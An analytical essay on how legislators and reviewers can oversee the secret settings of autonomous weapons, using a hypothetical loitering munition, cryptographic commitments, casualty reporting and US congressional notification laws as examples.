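While the bill was before Parliament, Canada's Information Commissioner told a House of Commons committee that a minister's power to block reviews would turn the new review body's broad mandate into "a mirage". Parliament then limited that power to operations still under way. The warning was too pessimistic, since the body has completed many reviews, but its access to information has been unreliable. Global News reported in 2022 that, according to the body, some agencies had delayed information or failed to provide relevant material that it had a legal right to see.

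Cabinet papers are another obstacle. A minister told a parliamentary committee in June 2024 that the law keeps cabinet confidences from the cleared parliamentarians, although the prime minister had made exceptions (openparliament.ca, 2024). The parliamentarians have voiced concern that some departments may be applying this protection too broadly to avoid disclosure.

Even if the committee had complete access, the government would not have to act on its findings. CTV News' *Top secret security committee reports challenges accessing information from government* reported that 22 recommendations from seven reviews had received no formal response. The law, as passed in 2017, also prevented members from relying on parliamentary privilege if they were charged with revealing secrets. A member who read a threshold aloud in parliament could therefore have faced criminal charges, unlike an American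 senator.

### An American board with one member

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes rather than weapons, has shown that cleared reviewers can reach a useful public conclusion from secret files. In 2014 it reported that it had found no case in which the bulk collection of Americans' phone records had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. Congress ended the programme the following year.

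The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025, President Trump removed its Democrats, leaving Beth Williams, a Republican, as the only member. The Record reported that without a quorum the board could not open or close projects, though its staff could continue work that members had already approved.

Two of the Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued, and a federal judge declared their removal illegal that May, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The government appealed, and Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reported that the appeals court would wait for a Supreme Court ruling on a similar dismissal. The Supreme Court ruled for the President in that case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, and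 Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* describes the ruling as giving presidents unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies. James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, was still urging the appeals court in mid-November to protect the board, but the precedent now favours the government.

The board's staff have kept publishing. In April 2026 they issued a largely favourable report on Section 702, a law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant. It warned that the FBI might miss threats if it searched too rarely for information about Americans. Critics quoted in Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) dismissed the report as one member's work. The board replied that it was following rules a full quorum had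 adopted in October 2024. Another, much more critical staff report found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats "lacks rigor and clarity", according to PCLOB's *Events and Press* page.

The remaining staff can still criticise an agency, but readers who can't see the files have lost a reason to trust a favourable report, because agreement among five people from two parties was itself evidence that a secret programme worked. Williams's term ran until January 2026, and the law lets members stay for up to a year afterwards, so the board could soon have no members.

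If Congress employed the weapons reviewers itself, for example at the Government Accountability Office, the President could not fire them, but the department might be slower to give them access.

AI companies have started to show outside reviewers material that they keep from the public. When the developer Anthropic reported on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received the draft with and without redactions, as well as other nonpublic evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages missing from the public version of another Anthropic report, and on answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each place where nonpublic evidence had informed its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, stated that no redacted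 information had been important to its conclusions except where noted. A defence ministry could similarly redact the numbers but always let reviewers tell the public whether those numbers changed their conclusion.

### Testing the invented configuration

None of these official bodies routinely runs a weapon's software. A competent review of the imaginary munition would need at least a military lawyer, a former targeting officer and an engineer who understands classifiers. They would also need a working copy of the software, because they could not learn enough about the effects of its settings from a table.

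The reviewers would start by collecting scenes that the developers had never seen. If the contractor knew that the test included a green lorry under camouflage netting, its engineers could train the classifier on green lorries under netting, and the munition would pass without getting any better at recognising other lorries. Reviewers should keep the scenes secret from the contractor and replace any that it learns about. This is hard because the department owns the best images of enemy launchers and of the permitted area.

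Before anyone runs the software, two military lawyers would separately read the written rule and mark each scene according to whether the rule permits an attack, forbids one or is unclear. Marking the scenes afterwards might tempt them to defend what the software had done. Scenes on which the lawyers disagree show where the written rule gives no clear answer and an engineer has had to supply one.

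The reviewers would then run every scene with the settings as supplied, change one setting, and run them all again. Suppose they have 500 scenes with a military vehicle and 1,000 with a civilian truck carrying only a driver, all on roads with nobody else nearby. The results below are invented but use the same error rates as the earlier examples.

| Settings | Military vehicles attacked, of 500 | Civilian trucks attacked, of 1,000 |
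|---|---|---|
| As supplied (threshold 0.95, harm ceiling 0.5) | 450 | 10 |
| Threshold lowered to 0.90 | 475 | 30 |
| Harm ceiling lowered to 0 | 450 | 10 |

A careful reviewer would worry about the last row, where the munition attacks ten civilian trucks even with a ceiling of zero expected civilian deaths. The software adds up the risk to civilians near the target, but once it has classified a truck as a launcher, it counts the driver as enemy crew. The harm ceiling therefore does not protect the people most at risk from a mistaken identification, which nobody could tell from the line "0.5 expected deaths per attack".

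Counting the driver could change the result completely. In the earlier area with 10 military vehicles and 990 civilian trucks, the probability that an accepted vehicle is a civilian truck is

9.9 ÷ (9 + 9.9) ≈ 0.52

If every attack kills the driver, the expected number of civilian deaths per attack in that area is about 0.52, which exceeds the ceiling of 0.5 even without counting bystanders. In the area with 200 military vehicles and 800 trucks, the same calculation gives about 0.04. A reviewer could reasonably conclude that the munition is acceptable to use in the second area but not in the first, although its settings are identical in both.

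Changing one setting at a time makes causes easy to identify but misses the effects of combinations. Lowering the threshold might do little harm in an empty valley but a great deal if the crew also extends the area to include a market. If reviewers try three values for each of the munition's six settings, changing one at a time takes 13 runs through the scenes, while trying every combination takes 3⁶, or 729. Adding every pair of changes to the 13 runs brings the total to 73, which is probably a sensible compromise, since people have to examine the surprising results.

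Even 729 runs could not prove that the software is safe in every situation. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), a law review article on overseeing automated decisions, Joshua Kroll and colleagues discuss the computer science result that no general method can determine for every possible program whether it will behave in a given way. Engineers can get around this for a particular program by designing it to be easy to check. The six conditions in the munition's table are simple enough for that, but the classifier, which learned from examples, is not.

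All this would take weeks, so reviewers could not repeat it for each mission. They could instead test the range of values that crews may choose from. A simple program could then check in seconds that the values in a new file are within the approved range.

### A fingerprint of the file

A reviewer could do all this work on the wrong file. The department might show the reviewer a threshold of 0.95 while crews load 0.90, or someone might alter the records after a bad strike. A cryptographic commitment, which Kroll and colleagues recommend for automated decisions that must stay partly secret, makes later substitution detectable. Coin Center's *How can Cryptographic Proofs Provide a Guarantee of Financial Solvency?* compares a commitment to a sealed envelope. The sender hands it over now and opens it later, and cannot change the contents in between.

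The envelope here is a short code that a hash function calculates from the file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any length into a 64-character fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

The department could use it in four steps:

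1. It writes the settings file, m, and picks a long random value, r.
2. It joins the two together and calculates the fingerprint, f = SHA-256(r, m).
3. Before launch, it publishes f or deposits it with someone it does not control, such as the Government Accountability Office.
4. Later, it gives m and r to a cleared reviewer, who repeats the calculation and compares the result with f.

If the department changed 0.90 to 0.95 in the reviewer's copy, the fingerprints would not match. The department also could not write a more cautious file after a strike and claim to have used it all along, because f would already be on deposit.

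Without the random value, publishing the fingerprint could reveal the settings. Suppose an enemy has learned the file's layout from a captured munition and can narrow its contents down to 10,000 possible configurations. An ordinary laptop can calculate the fingerprint of each one and check for a match in about a hundredth of a second, so the fingerprint would be almost as revealing as the file.

With r included, the enemy has to guess the random value as well. If r is 256 bits long, it has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷. A machine that made a billion billion guesses a second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all for one configuration. The department should also pick a new r each time. Otherwise two identical files would have identical fingerprints, and the enemy would learn that Wednesday's settings were the same as Tuesday's.

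Publishing carries another risk, because an enemy who saw a new fingerprint appear at three in the morning might guess that an attack was coming. The department could avoid this by depositing fingerprints in confidence, or by publishing one at noon every day whether or not anything had changed. The public would learn nothing about the settings from a daily fingerprint, but would know that a file existed on a certain date and that the department could no longer quietly replace it. This makes the secret a little shallower, in Pozen's sense, and a legislator could ask for the file behind a particular fingerprint.

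### Proving a limit without showing the file

A commitment lets someone with a clearance check the file. The department could also use a zero-knowledge proof to let people without clearances check a statement about the file. For example, it could prove that the committed file has a threshold of at least 0.90 and a no-strike circle of at least 500 metres around each hospital, without revealing anything else in the file.

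In one classic design, the department disguises its calculation in a new way each round, and the checker picks at random one of two questions about it. An honest department can answer either question, but a lying one can prepare for only one of them, so it has an even chance of being caught each round. After 20 rounds, its chance of going undetected is (½)²⁰, or about one in a million. Neither answer on its own reveals the settings. Newer designs replace the conversation with a single file that anyone can check.

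Such proofs can also cover what a system did. Kroll and colleagues wanted outsiders to be able to confirm "procedural regularity", which a blog summary of their work, *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), defines as making decisions under a rule announced in advance and applied consistently. Shafi Goldwasser and Sunoo Park go further in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017), proposing a system in which the public could audit records against rules even when both are secret. If the munition recorded the class, score, position, time, harm estimate and radio status for every attack, the department could prove that all the recorded attacks had met the committed conditions. An ally or the ICRC could check the proof without learning where the attacks took place.

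Proving that the classifier really produced 0.96 from a particular image takes far more computing than proving that 0.96 is greater than 0.95. One project that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute described had not yet scaled beyond logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model than one that recognises vehicles. The proof also reveals the limit being proved, so an enemy considering human shields would learn most of what it wants to know from a public proof that the harm ceiling is no higher than 0.5. The department might therefore prefer to prove a looser limit, which would reassure people less.

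Neither a commitment nor a zero-knowledge proof shows that the settings are wise. The department could commit to a ceiling of 5 expected deaths, apply it faithfully for a year and prove that it had done so. Both would also work on the file that ignored truck drivers. If the munition recorded a harm estimate of 0.1 beside a house where a family was asleep in the cellar, the proof would still confirm that 0.1 was below the ceiling.

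Neither method shows which settings were in the weapon that fired, because a crew could commit to one file and load another. A tamper-resistant chip in the munition could make this harder by calculating the loaded file's fingerprint and sending a signed copy to the ground station at launch. Reviewers would have to inspect the chip too, since a rigged one could report the approved fingerprint while the munition ran on different settings.

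Reviewers with clearances could also inspect stored munitions without warning. If 5% of a stock of 500 held an unapproved file, a random check of 60 would miss all 25 less than one time in 20. These inspections would give some evidence of the crews' habits, but the munition that killed a truck driver destroyed itself in the attack, so the only evidence of its settings would be whatever it had transmitted before it exploded.

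## Summaries of secret settings

Most people will never hold a security clearance or check a zero-knowledge proof, so they can learn about the settings only from a summary, unless someone leaks the settings or wins a lawsuit. The department that chose the settings usually writes that summary.

### Four kinds of summary

A statement of principles gives the standard the settings are supposed to meet. For the imaginary loitering munition, it might say that crews must identify a target with high confidence before an attack. That sentence would be almost useless to an enemy, but it would also give voters almost no information about the settings, because it would stay true after nearly any change to the settings file.

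A public summary describes the settings without giving their values. It might say that a general approved a lower identification threshold in April. A classified summary for legislators can add that the threshold fell from 0.95 to 0.90 and that the system now mistakes three times as many civilian trucks for launchers. It can give exact figures because it stays in a secure room, but its readers still depend on whoever wrote it. The British committee that examined the killing of Reyaad Khan found an important change between two assessments only because it had both original documents.

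A report of results gives counts, such as 40 attacks and three civilian deaths in April. The enemy saw those attacks, so it learns little from the count. But results depend on more than the settings. Three deaths could result from careful settings used in a crowded town or careless ones used in an empty valley.

### One sentence, two configurations

Suppose a department publishes this sentence about a new weapon: "It engages only targets identified with high confidence in an approved area." Two hypothetical configurations fit this description. The approved area contains 1,000 objects that the weapon could engage, and 100 of them are lawful targets.

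| | First configuration | Second configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Lawful targets engaged, of 100 | 70 | 90 |
| Other objects engaged on average, of 900 | 4.5 | 36 |
| Share of engagements that are wrong | 4.5 ÷ 74.5 ≈ 6% | 36 ÷ 126 ≈ 29% |

A commander under rocket fire might defend the second configuration because it stops 20 more launchers. It also causes 31.5 more wrong engagements, and the public can debate whether that is justified only if it knows about them. The published sentence is true of both files, so the public cannot learn about the additional wrong engagements from it.

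A tested error range would show the difference between the two configurations. Suppose testers run each configuration on 1,000 objects like these and record 5 wrong engagements for the first and 36 for the second. Allowing for chance with the usual 95% margin on the wrong engagements, the department could report, without stating any threshold, that between 2% and 14% of the first configuration's engagements are wrong, and between 22% and 35% of the second's. The ranges do not overlap, even after such a small test.

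These ranges hold only for conditions like those in the test. If dust doubled the rate at which the first configuration accepted other objects, about 11% of its engagements would be wrong. The share of lawful targets matters even more, as in the earlier example with civilian trucks.

| Lawful targets per 1,000 objects | Wrong engagements, threshold 0.95 | Wrong engagements, threshold 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
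| 500 | 0.7% | 4% |
| 100 | 6% | 29% |
| 10 | 41% | 81% |

A department could therefore make the careless configuration look better than the careful one by testing the careless one where half the objects are launchers, for an error rate of 4%, and the careful one where a tenth are, for an error rate of 6%. An error range is nearly as uninformative as "high confidence" unless the summary also gives the share of objects that were lawful targets.

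### NATO's Tactical Directive

In July 2009, General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) in Afghanistan, restricted air strikes and artillery fire on places where civilians might be. NATO released an unclassified version of the directive within days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Directive on Air Strikes* (2009). The text, reprinted in the ICRC's *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force*, mostly states principles but includes a few rules. Troops could not fire on a mosque except in self-defence. They could bomb or shell residential compounds only under "very limited and prescribed conditions". In place of those conditions, the published version has a note that NATO deleted them for operational security.

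Readers learned which buildings the rule covered and that it had become stricter, but not when a strike was still allowed. They could partly check that it had become stricter, because in late August an ISAF spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (2009) that the use of close air support, which had been part of about 30% to 40% of major clashes, had fallen significantly.

The extract was a poorer guide to what individual units were doing. When General David Petraeus took over in 2010, he found that some lower commanders had added restrictions, so their troops were working under tighter rules than the published ones. His replacement directive forbade such additions without his approval. The extract that ISAF (2010) published also revealed more about the exceptions. If a commander could not assess whether civilians were present, strikes were forbidden except under two conditions, both of which,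 according to a note in the text, concerned the risk to ISAF and Afghan troops.

Even with both extracts, it was hard to tell what had changed. Stars and Stripes' *New clarified rules issued for Afghan fight* reported that officials acknowledged that most of the new directive repeated McChrystal's rules, and that no outsider could immediately say how many rules were new.

In the third extract, from ISAF (2011), General John Allen told troops to presume that every Afghan was a civilian, and every compound a civilian building, "until otherwise apparent". The extract did not mention the two exceptions, so a reader could not know whether Allen had removed them from the directive or only left them out of the extract. It was also presented as an update to a Petraeus version of 7 July 2011, but the earlier extract dates his directive 1 August 2010, so outsiders could not be sure how many versions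 there had been.

Petraeus and a co-author later wrote that civilian casualties caused by ISAF fell by 41% from 2010 to 2012. Petraeus was not a neutral judge, and the United Nations linked the fall in civilian deaths in 2012 partly to less ground fighting and fewer air strikes. The orders would have had much the same effect on troops if NATO had kept them entirely secret, but publication helped McChrystal seek the support of Afghans, who could hardly give him credit for restrictions they had not heard of. A government that is not seeking such support has less reason to publish extracts from its orders voluntarily.

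### Counting strikes and deaths

The White House's *Executive Order 13732* (2016) required a yearly public count of American strikes on terrorist targets outside areas of active hostilities, which at the time were Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published the first figures the same day. Its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016) reported that 473 strikes from January 2009 to the end of 2015 killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants.

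Independent groups had estimated from more than 200 to slightly more than 900 non-combatant deaths. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's range was 380 to 801, according to Airwars' *Obama drone casualty numbers a fraction of those recorded by the Bureau* (2016). But the government and the Bureau nearly agreed on total deaths, with minimums of 2,436 and 2,753. Using each side's lowest figures, civilians made up about 3% of the dead in the official count and 14% in the Bureau's. Most of the dispute was therefore about whether the dead were civilians or combatants, a distinction that a weapon's classifier also has to make before the weapon fires.

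ODNI attributed the gap to intelligence that outsiders lacked and to false reports spread by terrorist groups. Both explanations could be right in some cases, but outsiders could not test them because the summary combined seven years of strikes and listed none individually. Jameel Jaffer of the American Civil Liberties Union wanted the government to publish the date, place and toll of every strike, after a short delay if necessary.

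ODNI's *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (2017) reported 53 strikes and one non-combatant death in 2016. It found no discrepancies with "credible reporting" from independent groups, although the government decided which reports were credible. These figures were still very useful because they included the number of strikes. From the first set, anyone could calculate an official average of 0.14 to 0.25 non-combatant deaths per strike, which is the same kind of measure as the munition's ceiling of 0.5 expected deaths per attack.

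Human Rights First criticised the Trump White House for failing to comply with the order, and in March 2019 the White House's *Executive Order 13862* (2019) revoked the requirement. Trump wrote to congressional leaders that the Pentagon's own report on civilian casualties was "more comprehensive in certain ways". That was true, but the report left out any strikes by the CIA because it covered only military operations. Congress then required a similar count by statute, but only until 2022, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict's *Reference Guide*.

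### The Pentagon's yearly report

Section 1057 of the 2018 defence act requires the Pentagon's report on civilian casualties. The Secretary of Defense must publish it unless he certifies in writing that publication would threaten national security (text reproduced in Department of Defense, 2019). Human Rights First's *Pentagon Civilian Casualties Report Contains Glaring Gaps* criticised an early edition for giving "only lump totals". Congress responded by specifying the report's contents in law in increasing detail. It required individual incidents, then an account of how the department had used outside evidence, and in 2022 the specific justification or authority for each strike.

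The latest edition of the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026), covering 2025, reached Congress in August 2026, though the law sets a deadline of 1 May. It attributes 153 deaths and 243 injuries to three air strikes in Yemen in April 2025. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon had counted only two deaths in 2024. Looser rules, a bigger campaign or bad intelligence could explain such an increase. The report does not help readers tell which, because it describes the authority for all three strikes in the same words, "strike authorities against a declared hostile force". That wording may satisfy the letter of the 2022 amendment, but it does not show who approved the strikes or how many deaths they expected.

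The report also omits the total number of strikes in Yemen, so nobody can calculate deaths per strike from it. For the attack near Saada, its table lists 68 people killed and 47 injured, but the paragraph below the table gives 47 killed and 68 injured. The total of 153 assumes the table is right. The department estimates that the report cost about $2,450 to prepare.

The independent count is higher here too. The Yemen Data Project recorded at least 238 civilians killed and 467 injured in the campaign, according to The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026). Some of the gap may close, because the Pentagon was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) counted 18 open cases altogether, including three in Somalia. These may stay open for some time, because the Central Command team handling such cases had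 shrunk from ten people to one, according to an official who spoke to The Intercept.

The report finds no civilian casualties from the strikes on alleged drug boats, although The Intercept counted more than 120 people killed in them in 2025. The department does not count civilians who, in its view, lost their protection by taking part in hostilities. If an autonomous weapon's classifier mistook a truck driver for an enemy, a report of results could likewise repeat the mistake by listing the driver as an enemy killed.

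The deaths at the school in Minab occurred in 2026, so they belong in next year's edition. The Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report* called for a separate account of that strike and a firm date for that account.

### Reports on changes to the rules

Section 1264 of the same 2018 act comes closer to requiring a summary of the rules themselves. The current version, in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, requires the President to report by 1 March each year on the "legal and policy frameworks" for using force, and to tell eight congressional committees of any change within 30 days. The yearly report must include the criteria for deciding who can lawfully be targeted. Its public part must list every change with its legal, factual and policy justifications, while a classified annex can hold the rest.

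These reports can establish that a secret rule exists. The White House's *Unclassified Annex Notification on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2021) disclosed that President Biden had set new interim guidance on 20 January 2021 and clarified it on 19 February. The classified annexes contain the more useful material. A footnote in the White House's *Annual 1264 Report on Legal and Policy Framework* (October 2020) refers readers to a classified annex for how the law applied to particular armed groups. That report was also more than seven months late.

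The latest summary, the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026), is three pages long. It discloses that on 30 January 2025 President Trump replaced Biden's rules for strikes on terrorist targets with those from his own first term. It doesn't describe how the two sets of rules differ or give a reason for the switch, although the statute calls for justifications. Its entry on the criteria for who may be targeted is "No change." Readers can compare the two sets of rules only because lawsuits had already forced the government to release both.

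Encoded settings could easily fall outside this duty. A department might classify a confidence threshold as a technical parameter rather than part of a policy framework, even if the same value governed every mission for years. To cover such settings, Congress would have to name them in the statute, as it did with the contents of the casualty report.

### What a useful summary would contain

Suppose a department replaced the first configuration in the example above with the second in April. A public summary could give readers most of the information they need without including either threshold.

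| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Version 7 replaced version 6 on 9 April |
| Direction of change | Identification threshold lowered; ceiling on expected civilian harm unchanged |
| Range | The ceiling is between 0 and 3 expected deaths per attack |
| Approval | A lieutenant general, the task force commander |
| Tested error, 100 lawful targets per 1,000 objects | 22% to 35% of engagements wrong (version 6: 2% to 14%) |
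| Tested error, 10 lawful targets per 1,000 objects | 76% to 86% of engagements wrong |
| Test conditions | Dry roads, daylight, some vehicles under netting |
| Certification | A named testing official signs that the file, the tests and this summary agree |

If a summary states whether a rule has become looser or stricter, a department cannot hide a looser rule behind an unchanged principle. The approval line identifies who is accountable for the change.

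If a named person certifies the document, a committee has someone to summon. That person also has a strong reason to read all of it before it goes out, which might have caught the two versions of the Saada figures. The signature is more useful if the certifier does not report to the commander who chose the settings, and if the signature covers a hash of the file.

The table deliberately leaves out one test result, the share of lawful targets that the weapon engages. An enemy would like to know whether its launcher has a 70% or a 90% chance of drawing an attack. The error ranges do not reveal this. If a is the chance that the weapon engages a lawful target, b the chance that it engages any other object, and s the share of lawful targets, the share of wrong engagements is

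W = (1 − s)b ÷ (sa + (1 − s)b)

Dividing the top and bottom by a shows that W depends only on s and the ratio b/a. The department could publish W for a dozen different areas, and an enemy who worked backwards would learn b/a but not a.

### What an enemy could infer from a series

Publishing many summaries may reveal a secret setting even if publishing one would not. An enemy who already has a copy of the classifier could run it on its own vehicles at every threshold, see which thresholds produce the published error range, and discard the others. A range as wide as 2% to 14% would leave many candidates. But if the department tested the same configuration each month and published every result, the enemy could average them. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of tests, so 16 monthly tests would reduce it from about 6 percentage points either way to about 1.5.

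Changes in a published range can also reveal the secret value. If the range for the harm ceiling moved from "0 to 1" to "1 to 5" after a series of small increases, the enemy could guess that the ceiling was now just above 1.

A Taliban commander reading the Afghan extracts in 2009 could learn only that some conditions allowed strikes on compounds. A year later, he could learn that there were two exceptions for cases where the presence of civilians was unclear, both concerning danger to troops. He might have concluded that fighters who stopped shooting and stayed indoors were safer from air strikes. He might equally have worked that out by watching when the aircraft came, and there is little public evidence either way.

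Most of the statistical leakage is avoidable. The department could publish one error range for each version of the file and repeat it until the version changed, which would give the enemy nothing new to average. It could report the harm ceiling only in wide ranges fixed in advance. It could also describe each version only after retiring it, but this would not protect a threshold that stays the same for years, and the summary would come too late to prevent harm.

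Adding random error to the published figures would defeat averaging too, but a public that already distrusts the department could not tell that error from figures falsified to make the department look good. Wide ranges have a milder form of the same drawback, since a ceiling could rise from 0.5 to 2.5 and stay within the range of 0 to 3. The line on the direction of change would still show the rise, but only the exact series would show that it was fivefold. The department could give that series to the defence committees in a classified annex.

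## Duties to notify legislators

A classified annex helps a defence committee only if the department sends it. A notification duty legally requires the department to tell named legislators about an order, event or change within a set time, even if none of them has asked. Senator Kerrey and Representative Thornberry knew which documents they wanted, but a committee that has never heard of a change to a confidence threshold cannot ask about it. Unless someone leaks the change, a notice may be the committee's only way to find out.

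A duty to notify legislators has five parts: the event that triggers it, the content of the notice, the recipients, a deadline, and a penalty for noncompliance. A weakness in any one of them can make the duty ineffective. Suppose a law required notice within 30 days of any "significant change" to the imaginary loitering munition, and a commander lowered its threshold from 0.95 to 0.90. The department might decide that the change was not significant, send a notice that mentioned only "updated identification parameters", or tell two committee chairs who kept it to themselves. If the law had no penalty, the department might not send a notice at all.

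### What the department must already report

The main American notification duties that bear on rules of engagement and autonomous weapons all require notice to the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses of Congress.

| Law | Trigger | What the committees get | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1067 of the 2025 defence act | A new or revised execute order issued at the direction of the President or the Secretary of Defense | A copy of the order | 15 days |
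| Section 1744 of the 2020 defence act | A written request from a committee's chair or senior minority member | Review of execute orders that the Secretary or a combatant commander approved | 30 days from the request |
| Section 1744, second duty | The end of each quarter | A list of the execute orders in effect, with summaries | Quarterly |
| 10 U.S.C. 130f | Certain lethal, capture and self-defence operations outside a declared theatre of active armed conflict | Written notice | 48 hours after the operation |
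| 10 U.S.C. 395 | A sensitive military cyber operation | Written notice | 48 hours after the operation |
| 10 U.S.C. 396 | Use of a cyber weapon; legal reviews of cyber weapons | Notice of the use; combined results of the reviews | 48 hours; quarterly |
| Section 251 of the 2024 defence act | A change to Directive 3000.09 | A description of the change and the reasons for it | 30 days |
| Section 1066 of the 2025 defence act | The end of each year until 2029 | Lists of lethal autonomous weapons with an approval, a waiver or a review under way | Yearly |

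The rules on execute orders are the most useful of these because they give the committees the order itself rather than an official's description. In a letter to the Secretary of Defense, Reed and Wicker (2025) set out two deadlines, a 15-day one that applies automatically and a 30-day one that starts with a request. This difference may be why news reports disagree about how long the department has to comply.

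Even so, a committee could receive every execute order on time and never see a threshold. If a unit several levels down changed its threshold from 0.90 to 0.85, the execute order would stay the same, so section 1067 would not apply.

The 48-hour duties are much faster, but they cover operations, and each applies only in limited circumstances. Section 130f would not require notice of an attack by the munition inside a declared theatre of active armed conflict, where most of its attacks would probably happen. A cyber operation counts as sensitive only if, among other conditions, officials rate it medium or high on a measure such as collateral effects or the probability of political retaliation. This spares the committees notices about routine operations, but the officials who rate the risk may prefer not to send a notice.

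Section 396 is the closest existing model for encoded settings. It requires the military to send the committees the results of legal reviews of its cyber weapons every quarter and to notify them within two days of each use. For autonomous weapons, the committees get only a yearly list. If the department approved the munition in January, they might not see its name until December, and the list would not have to include its harm ceiling.

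Because of Section 251, the committees may already know something the public does not. If the department met the White House's deadline of 3 September 2026 for updating Directive 3000.09, the committees should have received a description of the changes by 3 October. Changing a munition's threshold would not require a notice, because it does not alter the directive's text.

None of these laws appears to have its own penalty. Congress has had to add one afterwards.

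### The boat-strike orders

American forces began striking alleged drug boats on 2 September 2025. An execute order must have existed by then, so under section 1067 the committees should have received a copy by 17 September.

On 23 September, Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Jack Reed, its senior Democrat, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a letter requesting all the execute orders behind operations against drug cartels. They named eleven committee aides with clearances who would read the orders, which removed one of the excuses Kerrey had heard in 2000. They also complained that the department was not sending the quarterly list of orders.

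A second letter, on 6 October, requested any Justice Department opinion on whether the strikes were legal and a full list of the groups the President had decided the military could use lethal force against. The 30-day deadline for the first request passed on 23 October. About a week later, the Senate Armed Services Committee published both letters and said the documents had still not arrived.

The committee had already drafted a version of the 2026 defence act that would have frozen a quarter of the budget of the Secretary's whole office until the department started sending the quarterly lists. The final act, which passed that December, instead withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the department provided the execute orders and a plan for future briefings.

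It is not publicly clear whether the committees ever received the execute orders. Stassis (2026), in *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing, boat strikes*, reported in June that the Senate committee wanted to withhold three-quarters of the travel budget in the next defence act. The overdue material included unedited video of the boat strikes, the investigations of the Minab school strike and of three strikes in Yemen, and information on how the department notifies Congress of sensitive operations. Stassis did not list the execute orders among this material. They may already have arrived, officials may have let members read them in a secure room, or the committee may have decided that the video mattered more.

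The weak part of the law was its penalty, a restriction on travel money. The wording is hard to blame for the failure, because the trigger was clear, the law asked for a copy of a document, and the leaders of both parties on the committee wanted it. Restrictions on travel money are routine. The Senate committee's next bill has five sections that restrict senior officials' travel funds, including one that would withhold the Air Force Secretary's until the committee gets a briefing on a laboratory project. The 2026 restriction also applied only to money for the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026, so unless Congress has renewed it, the department may no longer have even that reason to comply.

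A legal duty to notify can still work, as it did with the cyber directive, but that law required a single document that people in both parties already knew about. If a duty covered every change to a weapon's settings, a committee would have to discover that a notice was missing before it could ask for it.

### An exemption that any committee could block

In June 2026, Reed and fellow Democratic senator Chris Coons introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate, which would write much of Directive 3000.09 into law. A senior Pentagon official would have to verify each autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. Each verification would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant". The Secretary would report to the defence committees every January on how the department was applying the law.

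That report would not have to mention settings, and a lower threshold might well count as a similar variant. An official could also put off an updated legal review during a conflict without telling Congress.

The bill has a stronger duty for weapons that no person continuously monitors. The Secretary could exempt such a weapon from the bill's main requirements only if three conditions were met. The department must have reviewed the weapon and found it safer and more reliable for the intended use than verified alternatives that a person supervises. The Secretary must have notified the defence committees of that use, and 30 days must have passed since the notice without an objection from any of them.

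The imaginary munition starts no new attacks after 30 seconds without radio contact. If the department changed that setting to let it keep starting attacks while out of contact, nobody would be monitoring it continuously, and it would probably need the exemption. This is a rare case where changing one encoded setting would lead to a notice. But the notice would only have to describe the intended use and could omit the threshold and the harm ceiling.

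The exemption could also free a weapon from the bill's testing rules, which apply to systems "covered by the policy" in its opening subsection. Exempt weapons are outside that policy, so the bill, read literally, would not require the department's chief tester to keep testing a weapon that attacks without supervision. A separate ban on using lethal force without appropriate human judgment would still apply, but the committees' 30 days could be the last outside check on the weapon that the bill provides.

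### *INS v. Chadha*

A legislative veto is probably unconstitutional. Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya, had stayed in the United States after his visa expired, and an immigration judge suspended his deportation. The law at the time let either house of Congress cancel such a decision by a simple vote. In 1975 the House cancelled the suspensions for Chadha and five other people.

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down this power, known as a legislative veto. The House vote had changed the legal rights of people outside Congress, which made it an act of legislation. Legislation must pass both houses in the same form and then go to the President, who can sign or veto it.

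Under the exemption in the Coons-Reed bill, the Secretary's decision also stands unless part of Congress objects. If one house may not block such a decision, a single committee can hardly have that power. On the Senate Armed Services Committee, 14 of the 27 members would be enough to block it.

Nobody is entitled to the exemption, and Congress could leave it out, but the Court's decision in Chadha's case suggests that Congress may not attach whatever condition it likes. Chadha was not entitled to stay in the country either, since Congress had created the power to suspend deportations and could have abolished it. The Court still did not let one house decide how the executive used that power.

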